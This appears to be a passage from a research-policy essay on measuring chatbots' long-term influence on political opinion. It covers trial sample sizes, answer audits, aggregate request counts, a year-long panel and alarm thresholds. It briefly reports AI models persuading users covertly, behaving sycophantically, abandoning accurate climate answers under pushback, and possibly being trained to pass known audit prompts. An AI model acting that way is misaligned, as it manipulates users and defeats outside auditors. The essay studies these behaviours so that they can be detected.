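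Detecting the effect of one overt conversation (0.36 SD) takes 15.68 ÷ 0.36², or about 121 people per group. Detecting the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034 SD) takes about 13,600 per group. Asking people the same questions beforehand reduces the number needed, because the analysis can then account for existing differences of opinion. If the earlier answers explain 80% of the variance in the later ones (R² = 0.8), the 13,600 falls to about 2,700.

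| True effect | Example | No earlier answers | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One overt conversation | 121 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.20 SD | Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, on social satisfaction | 392 | 196 | 78 |
| 0.10 SD | A small effect | 1,568 | 784 | 314 |
| 0.05 SD | A very small effect | 6,272 | 3,136 | 1,254 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 13,564 | 6,782 | 2,713 |

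The experiment behind the covert result had six earlier measures of each person's opinion, and the result's precision suggests that these explained roughly 75% to 80% of the variation in the final answers. Even so, with 2,566 people at the end, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more. The usual two-sided test would have missed a true effect of 0.034 SD about half the time.

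In the British experiments, persuasion rose by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. If answers vary as much as they did in those experiments, the repeated trial would need about 1,200 people per group to detect a gain that large, or 7,200 across the six groups. At £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary persuaders, a 20-minute session costs £4. One round would cost about £29,000 in participant payments, before fees and follow-up surveys.

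That number applies only if the old and new models are tested in the same round. Comparing the new model's effect with one from last year's round would take twice as many people per group, because the two rounds have separate control groups, each with its own random error.

Long trials need extra participants because some people leave and others ignore their instructions. In the field experiment, 81% of participants completed the final survey. To finish with 2,700 per group at that rate, a trial has to start with about 3,350. Ignored instructions can increase the required number even more. If only half of the people asked to use AI less do so, the measured effect halves and the trial needs four times as many participants.

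### Auditing the answers

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes. They suggest that outsiders could detect it by giving chatbots the same prompts over time and checking whether the answers become more politicised.

Some audits already exist. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, is building a public benchmark of leading models, which it describes in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. To detect influence, an audit would need to record, as well as accuracy, which side the answers favour, what they leave out, how often they recommend an action, and whether they raise politics when the user hasn't.

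Audits can detect small shifts because answers cost far less to collect than data from human participants. In the example of Ruth's city, answers about the road charge typically moved people by 5 points either way, and a shared lean moved the average by half a point. That lean is 0.1 of the spread, so by the formula an audit needs about 1,570 answers before a model update and the same number after it. A computer can collect those in a day. But an audit can't directly measure a shift in people's views, so the auditor would have to score each answer by a substitute, such as how favourable to the charge readers find it.

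Asking a model a question only once can give false reassurance. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. An audit therefore needs scripted objections as well as opening questions. It also needs to repeat each question on several days, because answers may change from one day to the next, as the title of Full Fact's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests. An auditor who asked once a month could mistake such a change for the effect of an update.

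A lean that appears in real use can also be hard to see in short test conversations. Velez and colleagues wanted their assistant to bring up a basic income about equally often whether it argued for or against the policy. On 100 test openings, it brought up the policy in 30% of conversations when arguing for it and 23% when arguing against it. The gap was wider in the first week of real use, when the assistant brought it up with 29% of participants in one group and 16% in the other.

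Companies might also train models to do well on known audit prompts, so auditors should keep some prompts secret and use ordinary accounts, including some with stored conversations. Answers can also change for good reasons. If Ruth's council introduces an exemption for hospital trips, a chatbot should start mentioning it.

### Counting requests without reading people's conversations

To measure how many people ask for advice, which an audit can't reveal, companies can have a model label each conversation and give researchers only the totals. Anthropic's report on the midterms used this kind of analysis. To protect people further, companies could leave out very small categories and add a small random number to each published count, so that nobody could work out whether a particular person was included.

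Detecting a change in the rarest requests takes a very large sample. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of the 250,000 conversations Anthropic analysed, or about 25. Chance could move that count to between about 15 and 35, so a real rise of a third would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 10 million conversations, the expected count would be about 1,000, and a similar rise would be obvious.

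Surveys can give a rough count without any company's help, but they count people rather than conversations. According to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), 32% of British chatbot users had sought information relevant to their choice in an election. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one September week concerned elections or voting. The figures come from different countries and dates, but both can be right because a small share of conversations can involve many people.

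Companies should therefore publish the share of users who seek such advice each month, as well as the share of conversations that involve it. They should also count requests for facts separately from requests for a decision. Ruth is using the chatbot as a reference book when she asks how much the charge is, but its answer could settle her opinion if she asks whether to support the charge.

Elections raise these counts for a few weeks, so the fairest comparison is with the same point in an earlier election. A sudden jump may also come from a new labelling model. A company can check this by keeping a sample of old conversations and labelling it again, although that means storing private conversations for longer. If people start using a chatbot much more for coding, the share of political conversations will fall even if just as many people ask about politics.

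### A year with less AI

No count or single conversation can show what months of use do to people. That takes a panel, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly. The panel proposed here would randomly assign regular chatbot users to one of four groups for a year:

| Group | What members do | What the comparison with usual users reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Usual use | Carry on as before | Nothing on its own, as this is the comparison group |
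| Less use | Accept payment to halve their use | The effect of the extra use |
| Reading and viewing | Halve their use and spend the time on books or programmes | How chatbots compare with older media |
| Unmodified model | Use a version that stays the same all year | The effect of updates |

Paying people to change their habits can work, as the trial that paid Fox viewers to watch CNN showed. Halving AI use is more realistic than giving it up, because many people need it for work.

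*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered medical studies, points out that trials of AI often test "moving targets". A company may replace its model several times during a year-long panel study. If users' views shifted more each month, a group that kept the same model throughout would help show whether long use or a newer model was responsible. Researchers would have to host that model themselves or get a company to keep it running.

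Velez and colleagues ran the closest existing trial, with an unmodified assistant for comparison. They built their own platform, so they could count every mention of a basic income. Building a platform removes the need for access to company data but makes recruitment harder. Fewer than one in 1,000 invited voters enrolled, and Republicans were 31% of registered voters in the three states but 16% of participants. A panel that pays people to cut down on AI use would probably also lose the heaviest users, who may be the most affected.

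Companies could get results much faster. When one introduces a new memory feature, for example, it could give it to a random half of its users for the first few months and survey both halves. A service with millions of users could easily find 13,600 people per group. Since the company has an interest in the result, outside researchers should choose the questions and publish the analysis plan before the data arrive.

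Linking chatbot use to people's later lives raises greater privacy problems. Lai and colleagues note that studying the effects of self-diagnosis with AI would require AI companies and health services to connect their records. Researchers could instead ask participants to donate their chat histories, but the people mentioned in them, such as Ruth's father, would not have consented. It would be safer to let researchers run approved analyses on the AI company's computers and take away only totals.

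Random assignment doesn't guarantee that a trial measures the right thing. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial that shows AI summaries save doctors time but doesn't show that they preserve the clinical meaning. Similarly, a panel might find no change in people's views of road charges and miss that they had stopped comparing sources. The panel should therefore cover several topics, record what people do, and include tests of their judgement.

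### Judgement with the chatbot switched off

*AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) offers a useful test of judgement. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, people with access relied on the advice less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

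These experiments measured what people did when AI was available, so they don't show whether the habit lasts without it. The year-long panel could test this by giving all four groups similar questions without AI at the end of the year and again a month later. If usual users were more overconfident than the group that spent the time reading, their prolonged AI use would be the likely cause.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, similarly distinguishes what people can do themselves from what they achieve with AI. It also cites evidence that AI doesn't always weaken people's own abilities, including productivity gains that lasted through outages. Outages could test dependence if researchers were already following a panel of users. But everyone loses the service at once, which leaves no users with access for comparison, and an outage of a few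 hours may measure only frustration.

To measure dependence, researchers could ask people how much money they would want to give up the chatbot for a week, then make the offer to some of them. They could also record how many people go back to it after a trial ends. A survey a month later would show whether the sadness that Kirk and colleagues recorded was more than regret at losing something pleasant.

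The comparison group matters here too. In trials with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* found that people learned as much about politics from talking with AI as from searching the internet themselves. Comparing AI users only with people who had looked nothing up would miss this. Some loss of skill may also be harmless, as when people who always have a calculator get worse at long division.

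### A review that stays up to date

In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first version of the AI Trials Observatory, a living review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. A living review is updated as new trials appear. Velez and colleagues cite the Observatory for the finding that, on average across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations.

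Such a review could show whether effects rise with newer models, and how quickly. It would not cover every kind of influence, because someone can hold accurate beliefs and still become more dependent on a chatbot or vote differently. A trend across its trials could also mislead if researchers test newer models in longer conversations or on easier topics. The repeated trial would reduce this problem because little except the model would change between rounds.

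Medicine has more experience with continuously updated databases of trials, and it isn't entirely encouraging. Boesen and Hemkens (2026), in *Topic-specific living databases of clinical trials*, found few that were public. Only two assessed the quality of trials, and only one offered data on individual participants, on request. They see the shortage of standardised, machine-readable data as a main obstacle. Persuasion researchers could avoid this problem while their field is young by publishing the exact model version, the instructions, the control group's task and the anonymised answers in a common format.

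*AutoAnalysis* (2026) applies a similar idea to research on how well people and AI work together, with a meta-analysis that updates itself automatically.

### Patterns that would signal a change of character

To show that AI influence had changed in character and not only in size, researchers would need results that more volume, more skill or more frequent use can't explain.

| Comparison | If only the amount has changed | If the character has changed |
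|---|---|---|
| Live conversation and its transcript | Readers with the same worry move as far as talkers | Talkers keep a lead a month later |
| AI and people, with equal speed and number of claims | They tie, or AI leads because it picks better claims | AI leads even when both use the same claims |
| Short and long use | The effect levels off as earlier shifts fade | The effect keeps growing past that level |
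| AI use and the same hours of reading or viewing | Unaided judgement is about equal | AI users judge worse, and still do weeks later |
| False claims from chatbots and from broadcasts | Someone corrects both about equally fast | Chatbots' claims go uncorrected for much longer |

In the second comparison, a slowed AI might beat champion debaters just by choosing better claims, a skill that good human advocates already use. Giving both sides the same list of claims would rule out that explanation. If the AI still won, researchers could look for another cause, such as people arguing back less with a machine.

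Growth over several months isn't a signal by itself, either, since ordinary influence also adds up. Suppose a chatbot moves Ruth by 0.02 SD every week, and a tenth of her accumulated shift fades before the next week. The total after a number of weeks is:

**total shift = (0.02 ÷ 0.1) × (1 − 0.9^weeks)**

This gives a shift of 0.11 SD after eight weeks and almost 0.20 after a year, where it levels off because the weekly gain then only replaces what fades. If a panel found 0.20 SD after a year, repeated small shifts would be enough to explain it. If it found 0.40 and still rising, something else would have to be contributing, such as growing trust that made each conversation more effective. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure the weekly shift and the rate of fading in the same people. The covert experiment lasted eight weeks, which was too short to distinguish them.

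### False alarms and thresholds

A programme with many measures will sometimes show a shift when nothing has changed. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If researchers report a shift only when a second sample confirms it, the chance falls to about 2.5%. But confirmation takes time and makes a real shift easier to miss, so both samples have to be large.

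Organisers should also decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Suppose they choose 0.10 SD after a year. They could warn of a shift if the whole 95% interval lies above 0.10, and treat the effect as too small to matter if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is undecided, and they need more people. By this rule the covert experiment, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.07, found an effect too small to matter over its eight weeks. A small trial with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25 would be undecided, though a newspaper might well report that it found no effect.

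The right response depends on how reliable the measure is. A change in an audit is easy to check, so it could lead to more tests within days. An effect confirmed in a long panel study would justify stronger steps, such as withdrawing a feature. Companies should also publish the threshold for a response before the trial, so that they can't move it once they know the result. Google doesn't do this for manipulation.

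The plan should also commit to the follow-up surveys in advance. Velez and colleagues cancelled theirs after a small first result, which can be a reasonable way to save money in a study of persuasion, but a programme meant to find slow effects needs the later surveys even if the first result is small.
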